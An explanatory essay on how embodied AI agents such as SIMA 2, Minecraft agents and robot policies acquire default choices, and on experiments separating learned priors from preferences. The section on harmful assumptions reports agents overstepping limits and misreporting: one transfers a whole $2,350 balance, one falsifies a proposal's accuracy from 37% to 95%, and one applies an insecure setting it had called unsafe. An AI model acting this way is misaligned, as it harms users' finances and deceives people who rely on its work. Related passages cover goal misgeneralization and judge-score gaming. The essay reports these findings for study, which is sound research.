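SIMA 2 clearly filled gaps without recordings from these games. The command "Find a campfire" doesn't specify where to look or what campfires look like in ASKA. The agent output a plan to start by looking around, detected something in the distance that might be a campfire, and went to check.

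It is less clear how much of this came from Gemini. The internet has a lot of writing about Minecraft, so Gemini probably learned a lot about the game in training. ASKA is a better test of new situations because it only became available in June 2024, but it requires many of the same skills as games SIMA 2 trained on, such as gathering resources and crafting. Gemini's original training wasn't enough by itself, since without gameplay training, Gemini Flash-Lite completed only 3.2% of the tasks in SIMA 2's training environments, and Gemini Pro 7.0%.

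Most of these tasks specify a result, such as harvesting coal, and leave the agent to work out how to get it. Success therefore shows that SIMA 2 can find a method that works, but it is only weak evidence of which result the agent would choose if several were acceptable, as with "get some food".

### When Gemini sets the tasks

After the main training, the team had SIMA 2 practise in new games without any human demonstrations. One Gemini model sets a task that the agent can probably achieve in its current situation. SIMA 2 attempts it, and another Gemini model scores a video of the attempt from 0 to 100, with 50 or more counting as success. According to DeepMind's announcement of *SIMA 2*, the team stores the attempts and their scores and uses them to train the next version of the agent.

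The tasks Gemini sets therefore help determine what the next agent learns. Suppose that in a clearing with berries, sticks and a deer, Gemini sets berry picking 60% of the time, stick gathering 30% and hunting 10%. The agent succeeds at 80% of the berry tasks, 90% of the stick tasks and 20% of the hunting tasks. If the next agent learned by imitating only the successful attempts, 62% of its examples in that clearing would show berry picking, 35% stick gathering and 3% hunting. It might then ignore the deer because Gemini rarely set hunting tasks and the previous agent usually failed at them, though an observer might think it disliked hunting.

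The scores can also shape how an agent responds to a vague command. If Gemini sets the task "get some food", the scoring model applies a rubric that penalises unnecessary actions, so a short walk to a bush would probably score better than a long hunt. Some of these defaults would come from the developers rather than from Gemini, because the developers wrote the rubric, adjusted it to match a small set of human judgements, and can change the mix of tasks by changing the prompt.

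In ASKA, SIMA 2 initially succeeded at fewer than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks, and after several rounds of the loop it succeeded at all of them. Its average score eventually passed that of people with several hours' experience of the game. But the scores came from the same kind of Gemini model that had guided the training, so part of the improvement could be the agent learning what that model rewards.

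A second experiment is more convincing on this point. The team let Gemini choose the tasks and asked it to focus on skills that help a player progress, such as crafting and building. When people then gave the resulting agent instructions in a new game, it built a shelter within an hour and got much further than the original SIMA 2. In 3D worlds generated by the Genie 3 model, an agent that had practised on city scenes also improved on most tasks in natural landscapes.

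### Four agents dividing the work

The four agents that defeated Minecraft's Ender Dragon ran on Gemini 4 Argon, a general-purpose coding model, rather than a model trained to imitate recorded play. Faldor and colleagues let the agents divide the work themselves and didn't suggest any roles.

Ten minutes into the run, an agent called janesick proposed a set of roles. Within a minute, auratian replied with a different plan, and gyldenia answered "Copy that!". They soon divided the work so that gyldenia looked for food, beds and flint, bulicame mined diamonds, janesick smelted iron and made tools, and auratian prepared a portal to the Nether, a dimension containing materials they needed.

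All four agents ran on Gemini 4 Argon, but janesick smelted iron while gyldenia gathered food. The difference must have come from something other than the model's weights, most likely the chat, the agents' positions in the world, or chance. An observer who had seen only janesick might have concluded that smelting was the model's default. Rerunning the game with the same names and a different starting world would show whether janesick smelted iron again.

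The agents also did things nobody had specifically asked for, such as keeping pearls in a shared chest and rescuing each other's belongings. When auratian drowned carrying all twelve items needed to open the dragon's portal, two agents sent bulicame the items' exact location and the time they would disappear. Bulicame collected them with two and a half minutes to spare.

Rescuing the belongings may have been helpfulness, but the team also needed those items to reach the dragon. A better test would be whether the agents rescued belongings that were useless for the goal. Many of the agents' other habits could come from knowledge of how people play Minecraft, since Faldor and colleagues say the model learned a great deal about the game from its training data. They report only one run, so it is unclear which of these habits would appear again.

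### Harmful assumptions on a computer

Filling gaps this way can do damage outside a game. *Just Do It!?* (Shayegani, Hines and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models as agents that operate a desktop computer. In one task, the instruction to send money didn't make clear the amount or the source account, and GPT-4.1 transferred the entire $2,350 in the checking account. In another, the user wanted to ensure that a proposal would be accepted. GPT-5 deleted the section on weaknesses and changed the reported accuracy from 37% to 95%, instead of just improving the writing.

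The first instruction omitted details that the agent could have asked about. The second specified only a result, and the agent chose a method that might work but that an honest user would reject. Neither case suggests that the agent had a lasting preference for large payments or false data.

Thirty of the benchmark's tasks involved missing or ambiguous details. On average, the models showed an intention to act on a harmful assumption in 74.0% of these tasks and fully carried it out in 42.6%. Shayegani and colleagues dropped tasks that didn't reliably trigger the behaviour, so these rates are a poor guide to how often it occurs in everyday use. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

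The prompt probably contributed. The standard prompt instructed agents to try their best and not give up easily, and the version for OpenAI's Computer-Use-Preview also told it not to ask for confirmation because the user wouldn't be watching. When the researchers added an instruction to consider safety and reflect before each step, the average rate of harmful intentions on these tasks fell to 58.9%. For Claude Opus 4, it fell from 56.7% to 20.0%.

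Some agents also acted against their own written reasoning. When o4-mini was asked to protect confidential files by giving everyone full access to them, it wrote that this was insecure and recommended a safer setting, but then applied the insecure one.

### General text, assistant training and gameplay

An agent like SIMA 2 can pick up defaults from general text, assistant training, and gameplay. A model learns from general text which things usually go together, such as trees and timber. Assistant training rewards replies that people find helpful, which could make the model more likely to carry out a request without asking questions. Gameplay adds the players' habits and whatever behavior the game rewards. If language models have preferences, as some studies of their choices suggest, an agent built on one might inherit them.

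Berenz, Kim and Schölkopf (2026), in *Declarative Reactive Robot Behaviors from Imperative Language Models*, offer a likely example of defaults from general text. They asked a coding agent built on Claude Opus 4.6 to program a humanoid robot from brief descriptions, such as patrolling a location and kindly keeping people away. The agent had to use a language in which the programmer states, in any order, what the robot should do under which conditions.

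The agent tended to put much of the logic in ordinary Python instead of the special language. Berenz and colleagues attribute this to the model's training data, which mostly contains programs written as step-by-step instructions. When the prompt included a short set of guidelines, the agent put four times as many logical elements in the special language as in Python, up from about equal numbers. The explanation is reasonable, but Berenz and colleagues didn't train a model on different code to test it.

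The sources of these defaults are harder to separate in SIMA 2. *SIMA 2* describes the starting point as a pretrained Gemini model but doesn't specify how much assistant training it had received. The gameplay data also contain some of Gemini's influence, because Gemini Pro added reasoning to them. If that reasoning tends to explain tree chopping as a way to get wood, SIMA 2 could learn the association from the gameplay data even though it came from Gemini.

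### Swapping the base model

An experiment could separate these sources by training several agents on the same gameplay, each starting from a different language model. Comparing SIMA 1 with SIMA 2 doesn't separate them, because their architecture, data and training methods also differ.

Researchers have already run more controlled swaps of the base model in robot policies. In *VLM4VLA*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) added the same small component for producing movements to nine vision-language models and trained them all with the same robot data and settings. Starting from a pretrained model helped, but a model's general ability poorly predicted the robot's performance. In *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026), changing only the base model's weights raised scores by 7.6 to 21.4 points. Both studies measured performance, whereas this experiment would measure which option agents choose when several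 are acceptable.

For the game version, researchers could take two models, A and B, each before and after assistant training. They would train all four on the same recordings, in which players told to "get some food" picked berries 70% of the time and hunted the rest. They would leave out any reasoning written by Gemini, since it could give every agent the same defaults. Then they would put each agent in an unfamiliar game, with berries and a deer equally close, and give it the same command many times. The table uses invented figures to show how often the agents would pick berries if a single source determined the default.

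| Starting model | Gameplay | General text | Assistant training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, before assistant training | 70% | 90% | 70% |
| A, after assistant training | 70% | 90% | 95% |
| B, before assistant training | 70% | 40% | 70% |
| B, after assistant training | 70% | 40% | 95% |

In the last column, the agents without assistant training default to the players' habits. Real results would probably be a mixture. Using an unfamiliar game matters because in scenes that the recordings cover well, all four agents might pick berries 70% of the time, regardless of their base models.

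The researchers would also need to check that the agents could do both tasks. Hunting is hard for SIMA 2. In Valheim, a player usually has to crouch, approach a deer from downwind and attack quickly. An agent that is bad at this might learn to go for berries instead, so the researchers should also give clear commands, such as "hunt the deer", and record which target the agent approaches as well as whether it succeeds. They should repeat each training run with several random seeds, because two runs from the same base model could also differ by chance.

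An agent's choices could also reflect errors in its vision. Zhang and colleagues found that the vision part of the model limited robot performance more than the language part did. If agents built on model B chose berries more often, B might simply be worse at spotting a brown deer among trees. Putting the deer in an open field would help rule that out.

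## Telling a prior from a preference by changing the training data

An agent that picks berries nine times in ten when told to "get some food" could have a prior for berries or a preference for them. More runs in the same clearing won't show which it has, because both explanations can predict the same choices.

### Why choices alone can't decide

Suppose that the agent has only a prior. The command rules out some goals, and the agent picks among the remaining set *C* in proportion to each goal's prior probability:

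$$\Pr(g\mid C)=\frac{P(g)}{\sum_{h\in C}P(h)}$$

Now suppose that it has a preference instead, and that *U*(*g*) measures how strongly it favours goal *g*. A standard model of choice makes favoured goals more likely without making them certain:

$$\Pr(g\mid C)=\frac{e^{\,bU(g)}}{\sum_{h\in C}e^{\,bU(h)}}$$

The number *b* sets how reliably the agent picks what it favours. At *b* = 0 the agent picks at random, and at very high values it nearly always picks its favourite.

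If we set *U*(*g*) = log *P*(*g*) / *b*, then *e*^(*bU*(*g*)) equals *P*(*g*), and the preference formula becomes the prior formula. This holds for every set *C*, so trying other commands doesn't help us tell a prior from a preference. Conversely, any *U* gives a matching prior once we rescale the exponentials to add up to 1. If a command's wording favours some goals without excluding the rest, both formulas gain the same extra factor and still agree.

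In the earlier clearing, the agent's prior was 0.5 for chopping the tree, 0.45 for berries and 0.05 for the deer. With *b* = 1, the matching preference has values of −0.69, −0.80 and −3.00. "Get some food" rules out the tree, and both formulas then give berries a 90% probability. With *b* = 2, values half as large produce the same choices, so we can't infer the strength of the preference from the choices either.

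Armstrong and Mindermann found a more general version of this problem when they asked whether a machine could work out what people want by watching them. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), they split a policy into a reward function, which scores each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns those scores into behaviour. They proved that any policy is compatible with any reward function, because one possible planner ignores the reward function and always outputs the observed policy.

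Some of their extreme cases closely resemble a pure prior and a pure preference. An agent could value nothing and have a planner that produces its usual behaviour. Or it could have a planner that always takes the highest-scoring action, and a reward function that gives 1 to whatever the agent does and 0 to everything else. Both descriptions fit the berry picker, as does a third in which the reward function penalises whatever the agent does and the planner always chooses the worst option.

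Choosing the simplest description would probably favor the extreme cases over a description that people would find reasonable. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. Any such program contains enough information to work out the policy, so it can't be much shorter than the policy itself. The extreme cases need only a few more lines than the policy, so they are among the simplest descriptions. A reasonable description is probably longer because it has to specify which actions were mistakes and how bad they were. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this last claim but don't prove it.

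They conclude that an observer has to add assumptions that watching can't supply, such as what counts as a mistake. Interpreting the berry picker takes an assumption too. If *U* can change with every scene, route and phrase, it can fit any behavior. It yields predictions only if it depends on the outcome and stays fixed while other things change. Researchers can also retrain a game agent from the start on different data, which nobody can do with a person.

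### What each explanation predicts

A third possible explanation is that the training examples do not favour berries, but the network settles on them anyway because of an inductive bias. The table shows roughly what each explanation predicts when researchers change one thing and hold the rest constant.

| What changes | Learned prior | Inductive bias | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training frequencies | The default moves with them | The default mostly stays, as long as the data still allow it | Depends on how training formed the preference |
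| Random seed | Agents with plenty of the same data mostly agree | Agents agree if the bias is strong and may split if it is weak | Agents may differ, but each stays consistent across tests |
| Cost of the usual choice | The agent adjusts about as much as its demonstrators did in similar scenes | The default changes if the obstacle hides the feature the agent detects | The agent pays small costs and gives way to large ones |
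| Available means | The agent tries a familiar method or turns to another familiar goal | The agent follows the feature it detects | The agent finds another way to the same outcome |
| Wording | The default can change if the new phrase accompanied other actions in training | Little changes unless the new words point to a different feature | The outcome stays the same if the words still leave the choice open |

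Only the first two rows require new training runs. Experimenters can change costs, means and wording without retraining the agent, but those tests show more about what a default does now than about where it came from.

*When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) reports that altered instructions on LIBERO Goal, the benchmark whose ten tasks share a scene, made robot policies carry out other behaviours from their demonstrations. A readout that used the scene identified the behaviour in 34 of 45 cases, while one based on the surface wording identified it in 22. This looks like a learned association between situations and familiar behaviours. In a separate test, a policy that had picked the wrong object followed that object when it moved, so adjusting to a moving target is weak evidence of a preference for it.

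### A made-up word with two possible meanings

*Understanding Early Word Learning in Situated Artificial Agents* (2017) describes an early experiment that changed the training data to see how an agent would interpret an ambiguous word. Hill, Clark and colleagues adapted the experiment from research on how children learn words. The agent sees two objects at the far end of a small simulated room and receives a one-word instruction. It earns a reward for walking into the right object and a penalty for walking into the wrong one.

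The researchers taught the agent colour words, which fit objects of any shape, and shape words, which fit objects of any colour. They also taught it made-up words such as "dax", which always went with a black pencil. The agent never saw pencils or black objects in any other context, so "dax" could mean black, pencil or both. They then tested the agent by telling it "dax" in a room with a blue pencil and a black fork.

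An agent that had learned eight colour words and no shape words tended to choose the black fork, as did an agent that had learned eight of each. Agents showed a clear tendency to choose the pencil only after learning 20 shape words and no colour words.

All three conditions used the same examples of "dax" and differed only in the rest of the vocabulary. The default for one command can therefore come from how people use other commands. How a SIMA-like agent responds to "get some food" could depend partly on thousands of clips with no mention of food.

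After learning eight colour words and eight shape words, the agent chose by colour, which suggests an inductive bias. Hill and colleagues suggest that colour is easier to learn because the agent receives it directly in each pixel's red, green and blue values, while it has to work out shapes from many pixels together. However, the 20-word condition both added shape words and removed colour words, so it is unclear how much each change contributed. The researchers also reported only the best five of 16 training runs, which may leave out agents with other defaults.

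Networks trained to classify photographs showed the opposite tendency. *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks* (Ritter, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) compared 15 networks that differed only in their random seed. Given an object and two possible matches, the networks chose the one with the same shape 63% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points. They were almost equally accurate at classifying photographs, so their accuracy did not reveal how much their preference for shape varied. On another set of pictures, they chose the same-shape match 96% of the time on average.

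Hill and colleagues think the difference from their own agent comes from the training data, because the photographs' labels distinguish objects by shape much more often than by colour. That is plausible, but the two experiments also used different networks, pictures and training methods.

### The yellow gem and the red line

Colour also seemed to matter more than shape in a maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues in 2022. They rewarded agents for reaching a yellow line, then let them choose between a yellow gem and a red line. The agents reliably chose the gem. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained more than 1,000 agents in a simpler version of the maze to find out why.

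The researchers first had to fix a visibility problem. The original software shrank each picture before passing it to the agent, which erased the line in about half the mazes but the gem in only about a fifth. Some agents may therefore have chosen the gem because they couldn't see the line. In the new version, both objects are visible and no dead end forces an agent to pass one to reach the other. An agent can still step on an object by accident, which happened in about 20% of runs when the researchers made one object invisible, so they treated choosing an object 80% of the time as a full preference.

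The researchers' first 100 agents differed only in the random seed, which set the network's starting weights and the mazes it trained on. Most chose the yellow gem over the red line, but several navigated well without a clear preference. When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents chose the line while others kept choosing the gem.

The explanation seems to be how the agents receive colour. Their images encode red, green and blue separately, and yellow on a screen is a mixture of red and green. An agent can therefore find a yellow line by detecting either red or green, and the reward is the same. An agent that relies on green can't detect a red line on a black background, so it goes to the yellow gem. Given the gem and a green line, it can detect both, and it goes to the line because that is the shape it was trained to reach.

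Ramanauskas and Şimşek checked this with 100 new agents on black backgrounds. How often an agent chose a green line over a red one accounted for 56% of the variation in how often it chose the yellow gem over the red line. Many of these agents can't see the red line very well, so "prefers yellow" is a poor description of them.

But colour channels don't explain all of the agents' choices. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained another 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, where only the red channel shows the line. They then offered the agents a yellow line and a red gem, both visible in the red channel. The agents split about evenly between the two, even though the yellow line had the same shape as the original goal, and the researchers say they don't know why.

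Some defaults were also very rare. Of 512 agents that learned to reach a white line, only one strongly favoured a white gem over a yellow line while still navigating well. An experimenter who trained five agents would have about a 1% chance of getting one like it.

### Newer maze experiments

Agents don't always favour colour over shape, even in similar mazes. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) rewarded agents for reaching an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. They trained 12 agents on one object each and 96 on two objects in succession. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first, covering 276 pairs with 100 attempts per pair.

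They summarised each agent's choices by giving every object a score. The probability of choosing one object over another depends only on the difference between their scores. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs predicted which object the agent chose more often in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. This figure includes agents from additional training runs with distracting objects.

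This consistency is impressive, since the agents never had to choose between two rewarding objects in training. But it doesn't show that they have preferences rather than priors. The scores work exactly like *bU* in the preference formula, so a list of prior probabilities would predict the same choices.

On average, shape influenced the agents' choices more than colour did, but the particular shape mattered. An agent that had learned to reach red crosses strongly favoured crosses, while one that had learned to reach red diamonds favoured red things. Brown and Young explain this with a model in which training on one object also raises the value of similar objects. In a simplified version, where all values start at zero and training continues until they stop changing,

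$$\frac{\text{value of new object}}{\text{value of trained object}}=\frac{\phi_{\text{new}}\cdot K\,\phi_{\text{trained}}}{\phi_{\text{trained}}\cdot K\,\phi_{\text{trained}}}$$

Each φ lists an object's colour and shape, and *K* is a table of how similar the features are to the network, which Brown and Young estimated from the agents' choices. Putting their estimates into the formula gives these values, as a share of the trained object's value:

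| Trained on | Same shape in blue | Red ring | Predicted choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 63% | 25% | Same shape |
| Red diamond | 42% | 47% | Same colour, narrowly |

Crosses have a strong effect in this model and diamonds a weaker one, so the simple explanation that colour beats shape because pixels contain colour directly needs revising. Brown and Young attribute the influence of shape to the type of image-processing network they used. But Hill and colleagues' agent had the same general type of network and showed a colour bias, and neither experiment isolates the cause of this difference.

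Earlier training also had lasting effects. An agent that learned to reach blue diamonds and then red crosses still tended to choose blue things and diamonds, although the second stage gave no reward for either. If both stages used red objects, the agent learned to value red more and the second object's shape less. Brown and Young trained each agent with only one seed, so any single result could be due to chance, but the averages over many agents are more reliable.

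Changing how often a situation appears in training can also have a sudden effect. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) rewarded a simulated mouse for finding cheese, which was usually in the top-left corner of a maze. The mouse could do well by learning either to find cheese or to run to the corner. They varied the share of training mazes with the cheese somewhere else from 0% to 10%, and also tried 100%.

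When the cheese was in the corner of every training maze, agents could succeed by learning to go to either the cheese or the corner. They went to the corner, an example of inductive bias. With standard training, they kept doing so until the cheese was elsewhere in about 10% of training mazes. In a similar game where the cheese usually sat on a dish, placing it off the dish in about 1% of training mazes was enough to stop agents from going to the dish instead.

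Abdel Sadek and colleagues explain how such a threshold is possible. Suppose the best possible reward in each maze is 1, and the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of mazes. An agent that always runs to the corner loses at most 0.01 reward per maze on average. Training can therefore get within 0.01 of the best average reward without removing this habit. Behavioural cloning shouldn't produce such a threshold, because it copies how often the players take each action.

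The researchers also tried training methods that repeatedly select mazes where the agent falls far short of the best reward. In the corner game, these methods worked well when only 1% of the available mazes had the cheese elsewhere, because the agent practised on those mazes more often. Anyone who changes training frequencies should therefore record which mazes the agent actually trained on, not just which were in the collection.

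### Swapping the frequencies in a SIMA-like agent

Researchers could run a similar test on a game agent that learns from recorded play. They would need a command with two acceptable results that are about equally easy, such as "get some food" in a clearing with berries and mushrooms. The agent can gather either one by walking over and pressing a key, whereas hunting deer is harder.

Researchers would prepare two sets of recordings. In the first, players who hear "get some food" in a clearing with berries and mushrooms pick berries 80% of the time and mushrooms 20%. In the second, the percentages are reversed. Everything else stays the same, including the number of clips with clear commands such as "pick the mushrooms". The researchers would then train an agent on each set, put both agents in new clearings, and give them the vague command many times.

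The player's choice of food must not be predictable from the clearing. If players always picked berries near water and mushrooms in the woods, each agent could learn a separate habit for each place. Varied recordings don't necessarily prevent this. Lian and colleagues found that, even on two diverse collections of real robot recordings, a policy trained without instructions reached about the same training loss as one trained with them. The researchers should also vary which food is closer and which is on the left.

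Suppose the agent trained on the 80:20 set picks berries 85% of the time, and the agent trained on the 20:80 set picks them 45% of the time. Both numbers are invented. A simple model relates an agent's choices to its training examples through the logarithms of their odds:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{berries})}{P(\text{mushrooms})}=s\,\log\frac{f(\text{berries})}{f(\text{mushrooms})}+\log k$$

*P* is how often the agent picks each food and *f* is how often the players did. The slope *s* measures how closely the choices follow the training frequencies. The built-in bias *k* is the odds of picking berries after training on equal numbers of each.

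The agents' log-odds are log(0.85/0.15) = 1.73 and log(0.45/0.55) = −0.20, a difference of 1.94. The log-odds in the recordings are 1.39 and −1.39, a difference of 2.77. The slope is therefore 1.94/2.77, or about 0.70. The average of the agents' log-odds is 0.77, so the built-in bias is *e*^0.77, or about 2.2 to 1 in favour of berries. An agent trained on equal numbers should pick berries about 68% of the time.

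Other results would suggest different origins:

| Invented result | Berries after 80:20 | Berries after 20:80 | Slope | Built-in bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the players exactly | 80% | 20% | 1 | 1 to 1 |
| Unaffected by the swap | 68% | 68% | 0 | 2.2 to 1 |
| Partly follows the players | 85% | 45% | 0.70 | 2.2 to 1 |
| Exaggerates the players' habits | 94% | 6% | 2 | 1 to 1 |

An agent that always took its most likely action could have an even steeper slope than the one in the last row. The researchers should therefore sample every agent's actions from its policy's probabilities in the same way, and turn off any run-time adjustment that strengthens the words' influence on the agent.

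The formula has the same form as an equation that psychologists use for choices between two sources of reward. *How do animals weigh conflicting information about reward sources over time?* gives that equation as a ratio and credits it to Baum. Taylor, Tevis and Morris (2026), in *Within-Session Matching Analyses to Quantify the Effects of Individualized Preferred Interactions*, call the slope *sensitivity* and report a value of around 0.8 in animal experiments. The equation for animals uses the rewards they received themselves, while this test uses how often other players did something, so 0.8 isn't a target for game agents.

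In Taylor and colleagues' sessions, a therapist switched sides of a playroom every two minutes. This helped distinguish children who sought the therapist's company, and so had to follow, from children who just liked one side of the room. Moving the berries and mushrooms around serves the same purpose.

### How much two agents can show

Two agents are enough to calculate a slope, but checking whether the relationship is a straight line requires more, such as agents trained on more lopsided recordings. If the model is right, an agent trained on 95:5 should choose berries 94% of the time, and one trained on 5:95 should choose them 22% of the time. Results far from these would suggest a threshold like the one Abdel Sadek and colleagues found, or some other curve.

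With 200 test runs per agent, chance variation in the runs alone would give the slope a 95% margin of error of about ±0.17, and the built-in bias could be anywhere from about 1.7 to 2.7. More runs would narrow these ranges but wouldn't show how an agent trained with a different seed might behave. Five agents trained on the same 80:20 set might pick berries 97%, 93%, 88%, 80% and 67% of the time, which also averages 85%. If the seeds differ that much, researchers would learn more from training another agent than from testing an existing one a thousand more times.

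Training a large agent from scratch this many times would be expensive. It would be cheaper to train copies of one finished agent further on the two sets. Jelley and colleagues did something close to this when they trained their agent on equal numbers of runs to each of three jumppads, and it began using them more evenly. But the copies would share habits from their earlier training. Brown and Young's results suggest these habits could last, in which case they would be measured as part of the built-in bias.

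The built-in bias is everything that the swap left unchanged. It could come from the pretrained language model, from other recordings, or from red berries being easier to see than brown mushrooms. Researchers could change the colours, or start from another base model, and see whether the 2.2 to 1 ratio shrinks. They could also use Hill and colleagues' method. If the agent had only ever seen red berries and brown mushrooms, a test with brown berries and red mushrooms would show whether it was going for berries or for red things.

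Another version could keep the "get some food" clips the same and change how often players pick berries after clear commands. If the agent's default for the vague command still shifted, that default would depend partly on what players generally do in such clearings, not only on what they do when asked for food. As with the base-model swap, the researchers would have to check that both agents could still pick either food when told to.

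### Training can create preferences too

A default that follows the training frequencies could still be a preference. People get many of their tastes from the food they grew up with, and we usually consider these tastes real even though we know where they came from. An agent trained on more examples of berry picking might likewise learn to value having berries, and then use whatever means it has to get them.

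Another game from Abdel Sadek and colleagues shows how this might happen. A mouse collects keys to open chests, and only the chests give a reward. In training, most mazes had three keys and ten chests, so every key was useful. When tested in mazes with ten keys and three chests, standard agents collected more keys than they could use. The training mazes produced this habit, but an onlooker could reasonably describe the agent as wanting keys. The experiment doesn't establish whether the agent would have given up any reward to get them.

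The frequency swap has the same limitation. Suppose two agents both pick berries 85% of the time after training on the 80:20 set and have the same slope and built-in bias. When a fence blocks the way to the berries, one agent picks mushrooms instead, while the other gets around the fence and other obstacles absent from its recordings. The second agent's behaviour fits the definition of a preference much better, but the swap gives identical results for both.

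A slope near zero, meaning the agent picks berries about as often whatever its recordings contained, doesn't show that it prefers berries. It might barely be able to see mushrooms. Swapping the training data can show where a default came from, but finding out whether the default now acts as a prior or a preference requires tests on the finished agent that vary how hard the default is to carry out and what means are available.

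Developers can still change the default by changing the training data it came from. In the invented example, training on 25% berries and 75% mushrooms should make the agent pick each about half the time. The calculation is the same whether the agent has a habit of going to berry bushes or a preference for having berries.

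## Testing a finished agent

An agent that picks berries when told to "get some food" should still pick mushrooms when told to "pick the mushrooms". The easiest way to test a default is to name the option the agent usually passes over, since this requires no retraining or changes to the game. If the agent switches, the default was only filling a gap in the command. If it keeps picking berries, something overrides the command, and it takes further tests to find out what.

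### Naming the other option

Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran this test on robot policies in *When Vision Overrides Language*. They kept the scenes of the LIBERO robot-arm benchmark but asked for a different task that was possible in each scene, such as picking up an object that had only been in the background during training. The table gives averages over four groups of tasks. π0 is the predecessor of π0.5, and OpenVLA-OFT is an open-source policy.

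| Policy | Touched the named object | Completed the named task | Completed the original task instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 28.8% | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 30.8% | 13.2% | 60.9% |

Missing skill explains part of the failure, because some of the new tasks involved objects that the policies had never handled in their LIBERO training. But a policy that only lacked skill should reach for the right object and mishandle it, and these policies mostly reached for the wrong object and completed the old task with it.

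Most of the evidence fits inattention better than resistance, in which the policy would understand the request and go for its usual object anyway. With no instruction, π0.5's grasps still clustered around the object from training. When the instruction named a different object, the grasps spread over both, so the words were influencing the arm in the right direction, but too weakly. Fang and colleagues then amplified this influence with a form of classifier-free guidance, comparing each policy's movements with those of a second policy trained without words. π0.5's success rate on the named task rose from 13.2% to 21.7%, and its completion rate on the original task fell from 60.9% to 36.2%. If the policy had been working against the command, amplifying the effect of the words should have made it follow the command less often.

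A few extra demonstrations also helped a lot. When π0.5 was trained on 20 demonstrations of each scene's usual task, it succeeded in 3 of 40 attempts at four other tasks on a real robot arm. Adding two demonstrations of each of those tasks to the training data raised this to 22 of 40.

Removing the usual object from the scene doubled the policies' average success on the named task, from 20% to 40%. Inattention predicts this increase, but the result doesn't establish inattention, because an agent that preferred the usual object would also do better once that object was unavailable.

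A command that tests whether an agent will depart from its usual behavior should name the alternative, not just forbid the usual action. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) put "do not" in front of the usual commands for π0.5, a robot control model. It still did the task in 29 of 30 runs, compared with 26 under the normal commands. Presumably it responded to the familiar scene and phrase, and the added words made no difference.

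Researchers can check a game agent for inattention by comparing what it does after a command that goes against its usual choice with what it does after no command. If the agent picks berries 85% of the time after "pick the mushrooms" and 85% of the time after no command, the words aren't affecting its choice. To show resistance, researchers would need some sign that the agent had registered the request, such as hurrying to the berries only when somebody asks for mushrooms.

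An agent that switches when told to may still have a preference, just as somebody who likes berries will usually pick mushrooms when a friend asks for them. Switching shows that the command outweighs whatever causes the default. That is good for the user, but it doesn't show what the agent is doing when the command is vague.

### Whether the words reach the action

An agent may ignore an instruction because the words never get into its network, or because they get in but have little effect on what it does. Grant and colleagues examined five robot policies that take instructions, in a study with more than 420,000 runs. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's internal activations, to identify what kind of prompt each policy had received, such as a correct, empty or negated one. The probe was right more than 99% of the time, even though the policies often behaved much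 the same whatever the prompt.

That rules out the first kind of inattention, at least for large differences between prompts. It doesn't show that the networks had identified which object the user meant, because the probe only had to recognise the kind of prompt. Finding a trace of the word "mushrooms" inside an agent walking towards berries would also be poor evidence of resistance, because networks encode plenty of information they don't use.

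How far the policies could manage without words varied enormously. On LIBERO Object, where the scene gives the task away, their success with an empty prompt was as follows:

| Policy | Correct prompt | Empty prompt |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100.0% | 96.0% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 93.0% | 70.0% |
| X-VLA | 100.0% | 60.0% |
| π0.5 | 91.0% | 31.6% |
| SmolVLA | 89.2% | 0.0% |

On LIBERO Goal, where the tasks share a scene, none of the four policies tested did better than 12% with an empty prompt. Lian and colleagues found the same pattern in policies trained with the instructions hidden.

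The figure for a single policy isn't very stable. Fang and colleagues measured 56.6% for π0.5 on LIBERO Object without words, against the 31.6% here, so details of the set-up seem to matter a lot. A blank command also doesn't reveal an agent's default if it stops the agent from working properly, as happened with SmolVLA. It failed in all 500 runs with an empty prompt, and in a smaller test it also failed with a one-word prompt.

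*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (Wulff and Cangelosi, 2026) comes closest to studying vague commands. Wulff and Cangelosi took 10,000 moments from recorded LIBERO demonstrations, altered the instruction, and measured how much this changed the movements predicted by two policies, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. They measured the effect layer by layer, by putting activations from the original instruction back into the altered run.

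Replacing a noun with a vaguer one, such as "fruit" for "apple", had comparatively little effect. Naming an object that wasn't in the scene also had little effect, and in GR00T N1.7 it mattered about as much as swapping in a synonym. So the policies were probably getting the object from the scene, without working out what the general word covered. The first result alone could have been sensible handling of a vague command, since an apple is a fruit. The policies reacted much more strongly when the instruction was blank or when "left" became "right".

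Wulff and Cangelosi compared every prediction with the original demonstration and ran no live trials. Their results therefore show that some words influence the movement, but not whether that influence is correct. Most of their estimates also come from a fast approximation. Its correlation with the exact method was 0.95 for GR00T N1.7 but only 0.09 for π0.5, so the layer-by-layer findings for π0.5 are much less reliable.

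### Making the outcome worthless

An agent that follows clear commands perfectly may still act out of habit when a command is vague. *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026) points out that the same action can come from habit, from pursuing a goal, or from both. Psychologists tell the two apart with *outcome devaluation*, in which they make the result of an action worthless and see whether the subject keeps doing it.

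In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them a second kind regardless of what they did. The researchers then gave one group an aversion to the lever food by making the rats ill after they ate it, and gave a control group an aversion to the other food in the same way. When the lever was available again, the rats with an aversion to the lever food pressed the lever less than the control group.

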